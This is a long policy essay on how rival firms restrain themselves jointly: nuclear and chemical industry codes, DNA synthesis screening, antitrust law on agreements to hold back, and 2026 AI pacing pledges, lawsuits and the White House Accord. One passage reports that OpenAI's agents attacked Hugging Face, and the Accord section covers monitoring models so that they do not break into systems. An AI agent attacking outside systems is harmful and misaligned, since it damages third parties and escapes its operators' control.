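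The average American reactor shut down automatically in an emergency about seven times in 1980 and fewer than twice a year by the early 1990s. INPO cannot take all the credit, because Congress and the NRC tightened the official rules over the same years, as *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* describes. But *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the advocacy group Project on Government Oversight, alleges that the NRC left some high-priority safety problems unresolved for nearly 20 years. If the group is right, routine enforcement explains less of the improvement and INPO may deserve more of the credit.

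Unlike companies in most industries, the utilities also sold their product in separate territories at prices set by regulators, so one that showed a neighbour how to run a reactor better lost no customers. They faced no outsiders who could undercut them within the United States, but they did abroad, and the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 damaged the industry everywhere. Operators responded in 1989 by founding a worldwide association for peer reviews.

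### Shared reputation or the threat of regulation

The agreements that succeed have two competing explanations. Companies may restrain themselves to protect a shared reputation, or because they fear what the government will do otherwise. Both explanations help explain why industries write codes at all. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes mainly in industries that the public and the government distrust.

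Neither a bad reputation nor the threat of regulation explains why a member would keep the code. The industry behind Responsible Care had a collapsing reputation, and Basta reports the view that the programme began as a way to head off an avalanche of regulation. But a threat to the whole industry gives each company only a small reason to act. Suppose a new law would cost each of 160 members 10 million dollars, and one company's clean-up would reduce the chance of that law by one percentage point. The company would gain 100,000 dollars, and the other 159 would together gain 15.9 million. If the clean-up costs a million, the company will leave it to the others.

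King and Lenox argue that a company as big as DuPont, which also backed limits on CFCs, has such a large stake in the industry's reputation that it gains from joining even if others free-ride. For other members, the threat has to reach the individual offender, as it did when the NRC could close one plant, an insurer could refuse to cover one utility, or the NIH could withdraw one university's grants. On this evidence, the threat of regulation explains compliance better than shared reputation does, provided that someone can identify the offender and the regulator can act against it alone.

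King reaches a similar view in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business. He writes that effective programmes draw on outside pressure, from campaign groups or the threat of government action, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance. Industry associations are poor enforcers, partly because competition law limits how far companies may punish one another.

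### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

DNA suppliers have come closest to putting this conclusion into practice, by asking governments to regulate them. They make DNA to order from sequences that customers send. In 2002 scientists announced that they had built a working poliovirus from such DNA, and some suppliers began checking orders for dangerous sequences. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter had a small piece of the smallpox genome delivered to a house in London.

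Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) recount in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* that seven companies formed a consortium that summer, partly to lobby for sensible regulation before anything went wrong. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive. In 2009, a German-led group was finishing a code that required a human expert to examine suspicious matches. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed an automatic check against a fixed list instead, which would be faster and cheaper but less thorough. Critics objected that many companies already did better, and by September the two had withdrawn their proposal.

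That November they joined three other companies in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose protocol still required a human reviewer. Members agreed to screen both the sequence and the customer, and to keep records for eight years. Eight days after the announcement, the US government published draft guidance on screening. The final guidance, issued in 2010, was also voluntary, but a 2015 report found that most suppliers followed it.

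Coverage is much thinner worldwide. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known providers have screening that an outsider can identify. The share of orders screened is probably higher than that 10 percent, because the largest manufacturers belong to the consortium and some others may screen without advertising it. But ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* notes that a single lax supplier can defeat everyone else's checks. Zakaria and colleagues also cite a test in which most providers, including most consortium members, filled orders they should have stopped from a fictitious customer.

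Screening also puts members at a competitive disadvantage. Expert review is expensive, and falling DNA prices leave less margin to cover it. A supplier that skips the checks can charge less and deliver sooner. This helps explain why leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, note another motive, which is that large companies can afford to comply more easily than small rivals can.

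| Jurisdiction | Legal status of screening in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | Condition of federal life-science funding, in full force from October 2027; bills to go further are before Congress |
| European Union | Proposed law with fines of up to 5 percent of worldwide revenue; adoption expected in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance since 2024; ministers are considering legislation |
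| New Zealand | Bill stalled over its provisions on genetic modification |
| China | No national policy; some large suppliers follow the consortium's standards |

The White House issued the American policy on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life-science funding must buy only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with software that NIST, a government institute, has verified. NIST will also test the suppliers, replacing inconsistent self-certification. A violation can immediately end a researcher's funding, bar the offender from federal money for up to five years and count against the whole university.

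The policy works like the trade clause of the Montreal Protocol because a supplier that does not comply loses customers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers account for 30 to 40 percent of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, so foreign suppliers have a reason to comply too. But the policy covers only the federally funded part of that market. About a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Drew Endy of Stanford, quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王方, 2026), calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but is unsure NIST will get the money to carry it out.

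A gene synthesis provider that sells only to private customers can still save money by skipping screening. *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (National Law Review, 2026) describes S. 3741, a bill that would direct the Commerce Department to require screening by these providers. Its reach abroad would depend on how much foreign providers value American customers, and a provider with none would have little reason to comply.

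## Competition law and agreements to hold back

The DNA suppliers agreed only to check their orders, so they kept competing for customers. If they had agreed to sell less DNA until screening improved, those customers might have sued them. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) forbids many agreements between rivals to sell less, and a good motive is rarely a defence.

The four firms' payoffs show why courts are suspicious of agreements between rivals to hold back. Each firm prefers joint restraint to a race, just as two competing shops would each prefer that both charge more. A pact to delay a dangerous product can have the same payoff table as a pact to keep prices high, because the table leaves out the effects on customers and everyone else. Competition law is designed to keep rivals in a prisoner's dilemma because customers usually gain from it, so firms that hold back together for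 safety are asking a court to make an exception.

### Agreement and parallel conduct

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. All of these need at least two parties, so a company that slows down on its own does not break this rule, even if its customers suffer. Several companies also do not break it if they slow down because each watches the others and draws the same conclusion. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers complained that regional telephone companies had stayed out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court rejected the complaint because each company could have had its own reasons for staying out.

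Companies can also make an agreement without signing or saying anything to one another. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a manager of Texas cinemas sent one letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients. He asked them to set a minimum ticket price for cinemas that showed their films after their first run. Nobody proved that the distributors had discussed the letter, but they largely did as he asked. The Supreme Court found an agreement, because each distributor knew that the others had received the same request and would have risked losing business by complying alone.

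To decide whether companies had an agreement, courts look for conduct that would hurt a company unless its rivals did the same. Restraint in the prisoner's dilemma is conduct of this kind. The more a firm depends on its rivals' restraint to make its own worthwhile, the easier it is for a court to infer an agreement. European law also covers "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate instead of competing but stop short of an agreement.

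### Two standards of judgement

American courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. Under the per se rule, they condemn an agreement between competitors without considering any justification. Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that courts usually reserve the per se rule for agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. An agreement among AI companies not to develop or release models looks like a restriction on output.

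Courts sometimes make exceptions to the per se rule. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football because teams have to agree on some rules to have a product to sell, though it still struck down the limits. Felstead notes that courts may also avoid the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of agreement. The inexperience argument suits AI companies better, since they could sell models without any agreement, but no court has ruled on a safety pause.

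The choice matters because customers who win an antitrust case receive three times their losses. If a jury found that a six-month slowdown had cost ten million subscribers $2 a month each, their loss would be $120 million and the award $360 million. The plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one company in the agreement, which could not make the others pay a share.

### Safety as a defence

The leading case on safety involved the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose code of ethics forbade members to bid against one another on price. Clients had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. When the government sued, the Society argued that price competition would produce cheap, badly designed structures and endanger the public.

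In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court held that, even under the rule of reason, engineers could not defend a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that it protected public safety. Judges may consider whether a restriction helps or harms competition, but not whether competition itself is good, because Congress had already decided that. The Court added that an exception for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act. It also observed that the ban covered simple projects as well as complicated ones.

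Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, suggests in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Lawfare, 2026) that a court might be more lenient with AI labs because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. The second reason does not distinguish AI very well, since people who cross a badly designed bridge seldom hired its engineer either. The scale of the danger is a better distinction, but the Court's reasoning did not depend on scale.

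The ruling still allows companies to argue that a restriction makes competition work better. AI developers could say that customers cannot judge a model's safety for themselves, so shared tests would help them compare products. This argument is reasonable for shared tests but weak for an agreement that leaves customers with fewer models to compare.

### Carmakers that withheld cleaner technology

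Rivals have also agreed to hold back technology that would have made the public safer. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to eliminate competition in pollution-control equipment. In 1955 they had agreed to share their patents free of charge, which could have spread clean technology quickly. According to the government, they also agreed that no company would publicise or install a device before the others were ready.

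Events in California supported the accusation. The state was going to require exhaust controls soon after it certified workable devices, and the carmakers said they could not supply any before the 1967 models. In June 1964 California certified four devices made by other companies. By August the carmakers had found that they could equip their 1966 models with exhaust controls.

The case ended in October 1969 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court approves and can enforce. The companies admitted nothing, and the government never had to prove its allegations at trial. The companies promised not to restrain one another's work on pollution controls, gave up the patent agreement and offered free licences on existing patents. For ten years, they also could not make most joint statements to regulators about emission standards.

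The European Commission, which enforces European Union competition law, reached a firmer finding in July 2021. Engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had met regularly to discuss AdBlue, a fluid that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. Between 2009 and 2014 the companies coordinated the size of AdBlue tanks and how far a car could travel before refilling them. Each could then be sure that its rivals would not clean exhaust more thoroughly than the law required.

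The Commission fined Volkswagen about 502 million euros and BMW about 373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about 727 million because it had revealed the cartel. This was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on limits to technical development, without price fixing or market sharing, so the Commission reduced the fines by a fifth. It also told the carmakers which kinds of cooperation raised no concern, including a standard filling pipe for the fluid and joint work on dosing software.

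These carmakers made the public less safe, whereas an AI pause is meant to make it safer. The legal objection is nevertheless similar, because the carmakers agreed not to compete on a quality that some customers valued, and AI subscribers value capability. The Commission's list of acceptable cooperation also suggests that AI companies run less legal risk when they standardise a safety test than when they agree on how capable their next models may be.

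### A washing-machine agreement that survived

European law allows some joint restraint. In the late 1990s manufacturers and importers with more than 90 percent of European washing-machine sales agreed to stop producing and importing the least efficient models. They notified the Commission, which found that the agreement restricted competition because customers would have fewer models to choose from and some would pay more. The Commission nevertheless cleared the agreement in January 1999.

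The Commission estimated that the environmental benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of the better machines. Buyers would also recover the extra cost through lower electricity bills within 9 to 40 months, depending on how they used the machine. The companies could still compete on price and make machines more efficient than the agreement required.

The washing-machine agreement set a minimum for quality, while the carmakers' agreement in effect set a maximum. An AI pause would limit capability, like the carmakers' agreement, but would benefit outsiders, like the washing-machine agreement. Its supporters would have to show that customers receive a fair share of the benefit, that the restriction is indispensable and that enough competition remains. Washing-machine buyers could see their benefit in lower electricity bills, but AI subscribers would have to accept an estimate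 of a danger that had not yet materialised.

Companies now also have to make this judgement themselves, because in 2004 the European Union abolished the system under which the washing-machine companies had submitted their agreement and waited for clearance.

### The cigarette companies' offer

In July 1969 Joseph Cullman, the head of Philip Morris, told a Senate subcommittee that the cigarette companies would stop advertising on television and radio if Congress protected them from antitrust law. Each company advertised partly to keep smokers from switching to its rivals, so all of them could save money by stopping together. From 1967, broadcasters that carried cigarette advertisements also had to air anti-smoking messages, which seemed to be reducing sales.

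Congress did not grant the exemption and instead banned the advertisements from 2 January 1971. The companies' spending on advertising fell from about 361 million dollars in 1970 to 252 million in 1971, and their profits rose. Many anti-smoking messages disappeared too, because stations no longer had to carry them. Cigarette consumption per adult, which had been falling, rose slightly for the next few years.

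E. Woodrow Eckard found signs in *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban* (1991) that the US ban on broadcast cigarette advertising had weakened competition between brands, because new brands had lost their best way of attracting smokers. The ban was legal because Congress had imposed it, but a law requiring restraint can benefit companies as much as a private agreement would. Nobody can tell how many smokers would have quit if cigarette advertisements and anti-smoking messages had both stayed on the air.

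### Five forms of an AI pause

Felstead's two analyses build on a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers stop work when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. The table includes the four versions in that proposal and adds the publicly conditional promise.

| Form of pause | Is there an agreement between rivals? | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral: a company decides alone | No | Low |
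| Publicly conditional: a company says it will stop if others do | Perhaps, if a rival accepts | Depends on the reply and the details |
| Collective: rivals sign a contract to stop | Yes | High, probably under the per se rule |
| Shared auditor: each company signs separately with one auditor | Perhaps, through the linked promises | Intermediate |
| Required by law | No | Almost none |

Public pressure does not turn a unilateral pause into an agreement. A public conditional promise is harder to classify, and Felstead uses OpenAI's charter as an example. OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, it will stop competing with that rival and start assisting it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist a rival that had not accepted its help, and that acceptance might create an agreement to restrict output.

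A conditional statement can also create legal risk if no rival accepts it. In 2004 the chief executive of Valassis, which printed newspaper coupon inserts, told investors on a public call that his company would stop fighting for market share and raise its prices, but would resume the price war if its only rival did not respond in kind. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treated this as an invitation to collude, which can be unlawful even without an agreement. Valassis settled in 2006 without admitting a violation. An AI company that publishes a conditional safety pledge makes a promise of a similar form, though it has a better reason to speak in public because it is also trying to persuade governments.

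A contract is the riskiest way to agree to a pause because it is itself proof of the agreement. Felstead points out that commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defection make a pause work, but a plaintiff would also use them to show that an agreement exists. The named inspector and deposit in the conditional pledge from the section on reciprocal pledges made it credible, but they would also help a plaintiff prove an agreement.

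With a shared auditor, the companies have no formal agreement with one another. Each promises the auditor that it will stop if its own model or a rival's fails the tests. Felstead thinks this arrangement is more defensible, especially if the tests are objective and leave the auditor no discretion, but he warns that one company's failure would still reduce another's output. A court could also infer an agreement, as the Supreme Court did from the eight film distributors' dealings with the same cinema manager, although they had no contract with one another.

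Felstead considers a legal requirement the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. Writing in June 2026, he saw no sign that Congress would soon pass one. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* has since reported that Democrats plan to pursue legislation on independent AI testing and corporate liability when the new Congress meets in January 2027. A law on testing would not by itself authorise a pause.

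### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026 four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in federal court in northern California. Each pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and they want to represent paid subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development, which would reduce the value of their subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

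The plaintiffs rely mainly on public statements. They say that most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay on pacing and the heads of the other three companies endorsed it. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that the plaintiffs deny that competitors may "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". This wording is close to the Supreme Court's reasoning about the engineers.

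According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation or an antitrust exemption. American courts generally protect joint appeals to the government, even when rivals want a law that would reduce competition. The plaintiffs must therefore show that the companies also promised something to one another.

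The public evidence for such a promise is mixed. As in the cinema case, one party issued an invitation that every rival could see, and the rivals responded quickly. The July statement suggests that none of them expected to slow down alone, which helps the plaintiffs, but it called for governments to support a global effort and so looks like a protected appeal to government. In his post, Altman endorsed pacing and promised to admit independent evaluators, but he gave no date or amount for a slowdown. He wrote that OpenAI had been discussing the subject internally for weeks, which is consistent with an independent decision.

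The plaintiffs must also prove their own losses, even if the court applies the per se rule and they do not have to prove harm to the market as a whole. Anthropic has since postponed a large training run, but the plaintiffs would have to connect the delay to an agreement and estimate what a model that does not exist would have been worth to them.

By December the reported rulings concerned procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, and in late October the plaintiffs urged the judge to refuse (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In mid-November the judge denied the company's request to separate itself (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The case was still a proposed class action, and the ruling did not settle whether the four companies had agreed to anything.

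Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation. If it survives long enough, the plaintiffs' lawyers can demand internal messages, and a company's legal department may prefer to cancel the next meeting about pacing. Felstead argues that this deters companies whether or not courts would eventually uphold their safety agreements.

### Proposed relief

Congress could extend the exemption in the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993. Under the act, courts judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government in advance face ordinary rather than triple damages. The act excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product, so it probably does not cover a pause. Felstead proposes an exception for pauses that respond to specified dangers, have a time limit and follow a transparent, reviewable process.

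A narrower exemption would cover only information sharing. A 2015 law lets companies share warnings about cyberattacks without breaching antitrust law, and the Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar provision for risks from frontier AI models. Under the draft, one developer could warn the others that a model had shown a dangerous capability. The draft protects exchanges of information and assistance, so it would not clearly protect a promise to stop training.

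The Justice Department and the FTC could act without Congress by publishing guidance. They withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and by June 2026 had opened a joint inquiry into the subject. The old guidelines offered "safety zones" to companies with a combined market share of no more than 20 percent, or to research projects with at least three independent competitors. The leading AI developers would probably have failed both tests if they had all joined one collaboration, so new guidance would have to treat safety work separately.

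Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter about a specific plan. The department may reply that it does not intend to sue, that it does, or that it declines to say. Felstead suspects that AI companies have not asked because they fear the third reply, which could leave them less certain than before and draw an investigation.

Federal agencies use letters and guidelines to state what they intend to do, but they can change their minds. These documents also do not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. Four subscribers brought their case only six days after Amodei's essay, which suggests that federal forbearance would not be enough.

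In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the government could mediate talks between the companies, or at least issue a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. A waiver for conversations would not necessarily cover an agreement that resulted from them. Felstead points to a stronger option, section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president arrange voluntary agreements among companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it during the Covid-19 pandemic to let competing companies coordinate supplies of protective equipment. Officials would have to argue that pausing an industry also serves national defence, a less obvious use of the law than increasing production.

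One government's approval may not protect companies from antitrust action by another. In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to meet emission standards stricter than those the Trump administration wanted. The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation within weeks and closed it without action in February 2020. Companies joining an international pause would need antitrust relief under European law too, and perhaps under the laws of every country where they sell their models.

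### Keeping the safeguards

Felstead opposes a general exemption from competition law for AI companies. The industry is already concentrated, and he argues that any mechanism for safety agreements needs conditions that prevent companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion. The leading companies also depend on one another commercially. Anthropic pays Musk's SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power and accounted for about a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to IBTimes UK. Such ties make a safety agreement easier to enforce, because rivals have more ways to punish a company that leaves it, but they also make a price agreement easier to hide, because rivals have more reasons to talk.

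Companies have misused safety rules before. In 1980 makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, learned that an association was about to admit plastic conduit to its widely used electrical code. They recruited 230 new members to vote against the proposal at the association's annual meeting, and it failed 394 to 390. A plastics company sued and won $3.8 million, which the court tripled. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to treat the steel companies' campaign as a protected appeal to government, although many states adopted the code as law. If the leading AI companies wrote an auditor's tests, those tests could exclude a newcomer in much the same way.

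As a safeguard, the Law Reform Institute's draft would let the Justice Department and the FTC ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct that the exemption would otherwise protect. Other conditions follow from the earlier cases. Companies could publish their agreement, which the carmakers did not do. They could also keep prices and customers out of the talks and leave each developer free to exceed the agreed safety precautions, as washing-machine makers could exceed the efficiency standard.

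Regulators could also watch what subscribers pay during a pause. Rising profits would be ambiguous evidence, because a company that postpones a training run saves its cost, much as the cigarette companies saved the cost of television advertising. Rising subscription prices for the same models would be a clearer sign that the companies were using the pause to stop competing.

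## Conditional pledges by AI companies

AI developers have made nearly all their pledges of restraint to the public rather than to one another, and competition law gives companies a reason to avoid contracts with each other. Some developers have offered to hold back under stated conditions, while others have kept the right to relax their safeguards if rivals are less careful.

### OpenAI's charter and the Seoul commitments

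OpenAI's 2018 charter promises help to a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does. It suggests that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, so OpenAI would judge how close the rival was and whether it was careful enough. A company with billions invested in its own models has a strong incentive to judge a competitor strictly.

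OpenAI also proposed limiting the pace of AI development long before its competitors did. In May 2023, Altman and two co-founders suggested a government-led project or a collective agreement to limit the growth of AI capability, according to Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare*. *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI* (Das, 2025) reports that in November 2025 the company said laboratories should agree on shared safety principles and "mechanisms to reduce race dynamics". Neither proposal committed OpenAI to anything if other companies declined.

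In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each promised to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not bring the risk below that level. No company's promise depended on another's, but each company chose its own threshold and judged whether a model had crossed it. The signers also promised to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, but several missed the deadline without penalty.

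### Clauses that loosen safeguards

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards its models need at each level of danger. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's.

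Google DeepMind had added a broader condition to its Frontier Safety Framework that February. It said that some precautions protect society only if all the relevant developers take them, and that whether it adopted them might depend on what the others did.

Anthropic had gone further than either company in 2023, when it promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind what its models required. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Under its new policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Amodei has since written that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have a large enough lead to be obliged to pause. If it did, pausing would shrink that lead and weaken its reason to continue the pause.

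### Why the direction of the condition matters

An offer to join a slowdown ("we will hold back if you do") and a loosening clause ("we will stop holding back if you don't") can amount to the same policy when every company can see what the others are doing. When companies are unsure, one that has made the offer keeps racing until it has evidence that its rivals have slowed, while one with a loosening clause holds back until it has evidence that a rival has not.

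Suppose outsiders can establish what a rival is doing only half the time.

| | If the rival is holding back | If the rival is racing |
|---|---|---|
| "We will hold back if you do" | The company holds back half the time | It never holds back |
| "We will stop holding back if you don't" | The company always holds back | It holds back half the time |

The loosening clause produces more restraint in both columns. It also puts the company at a greater disadvantage, because half the time it holds back while its rival races. This may be why companies have attached loosening clauses to precautions with a manageable burden, such as tests before release, and have offered to pause only if others pause too.

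A loosening clause can also spread one company's lapse to the rest. Suppose three developers each test a new model for six months before release and a fourth tests for one month. Each of the three could then cut its testing to slightly more than a month. OpenAI did not promise to restore its old requirements if the rival later improved. In Cramton and colleagues' ten-player example, the lowest pledge also set the level for everyone, but raising that pledge raised everyone else's contribution too. Under these frameworks, a developer that tests for longer does not trigger a similar increase from its rivals.

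OpenAI's clause might still deter a rival that expected others to lower their standards too, much as fear of retaliation helped restrain the use of poison gas. But "may adjust" is a weak threat, and OpenAI would need time to confirm that the risks had changed. In the meantime, a rival that skipped its tests to reach customers sooner would keep its head start.

### Anthropic's offer of June 2026

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic made the most explicit offer so far to join a slowdown. In *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro, who heads the company's research institute, and co-founder Jack Clark discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors. They proposed that developers build systems for checking whether others had slowed down. If such systems existed, they wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that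 other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

Anthropic's wording, "We expect", is a forecast, so the company could change its mind without breaking a promise. The offer also has two conditions, since the checking systems must exist before the rivals' conduct matters. Favaro and Clark acknowledged that a credible pause requires specifying what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. They left all three open, so no rival could have accepted the offer as it stood.

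They also explained why the checks would be harder than those on missiles. A company can hide a training run far more easily than a silo, and the chips and electricity involved have many other uses. A company that kept going while the others paused could take the lead. They cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as proof that verification is possible, but added that such systems took decades to build and that AI developers do not have that long.

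Favaro and Clark saw less value in one laboratory stopping alone. They wrote that any laboratory could do this immediately, but that it would change who was in front without creating the wider deliberation they wanted. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to spend the following months discussing coordination with policymakers, researchers, civil society groups and other developers.

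### Employees ask for the option

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The signers included the heads of science at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

The signers spoke for themselves and did not commit their employers to anything, but their statement is useful evidence of what people inside the companies want. They wrote that competitive pressure kept each company from slowing down on its own, and that the world might need the option to buy time. If the companies share that view, they are not in the Deadlock game, where each would rather race than hold back together, and better assurance might change what they do. However, asking for the option to slow down is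 much easier than slowing down, so the statement is weaker evidence that the signers would accept an actual slowdown.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped establish common knowledge, in which all parties know something and know that the others know it too. This matters in an assurance game, where doubt about rivals alone can start a race. Schulman also wanted the laboratories to start designing mechanisms before the government became involved.

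### The September essay and its replies

Amodei had signed the July statement, and in September he proposed a plan of his own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that he had changed his view because AI had begun to speed up AI research sharply since about the summer, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He argued that the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because models were then too weak to reveal much about the dangers. He thought that current models could teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

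He said "pacing" meant giving companies enough time to make each model safe, not halting training. Anthropic committed itself only to the first of his three steps, admitting embedded evaluators. In the second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law prevented such agreements. The third was coordination with authoritarian governments. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that, under this plan, actually slowing down always depends on others. The second step did not specify a rate, a date or a list of companies, so rivals had no definite terms to accept.

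Altman, Musk and Hassabis all replied supportively within days, but only Altman committed his company to anything, by promising to match the evaluators. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk had fully endorsed the plan. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, set the condition that no handful of entities should control the mechanism, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026).

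On 14 September Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law, and that it now writes a "safety case" before any reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. A safety case is an explicit argument, with evidence, that an activity is safe enough to begin. Altman acknowledged, in posts quoted by The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, that earlier frameworks had concentrated on finished models. OpenAI writes these cases whatever its rivals do, and writing them takes time, so this was a small unilateral slowdown, though OpenAI still decides whether its own case is good enough.

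### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company promised four layers of control:

- It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that they do not break into technical systems.
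- An internal team will check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board will receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

The Accord has no penalties and does not limit the pace of development. The signers said it might make sense to write the measures into law over time, and that they would carry them out whether or not the law required it. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, they named no common auditor or single testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

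The Accord therefore resembles the chemical industry's early Responsible Care programme. Two companies could comply while one released models twice as fast as the other. The third layer improves on Responsible Care by requiring an outside check, but each company chooses its own auditor, who reports to the company's board.

The Accord does not address the pace of AI development, which probably made it easier to sign. Zuckerberg welcomed it as "a significant positive step", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Two weeks earlier, ETV Bharat had reported him as implying that the industry did not need to slow down together. Amodei, who wanted a slowdown, signed the same text.

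### Pauses that companies made alone

The companies have slowed some of their work, but none of these pauses was conditional on a rival doing the same. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. It later said this had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive after the Hugging Face incident.

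Anthropic's longest delay came before any of the pacing essays, when it withheld Mythos, then its most powerful model, from February to June. Amodei wrote in October that this had probably lost the company much of a several-month lead. Anthropic's best-known delay is the postponement of its next model's main training from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that no safety incident prompted the postponement and that the company used the time to fix more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers to safety and related work, with more than 100 to follow, and now runs its most sensitive models only on tightly restricted computers, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

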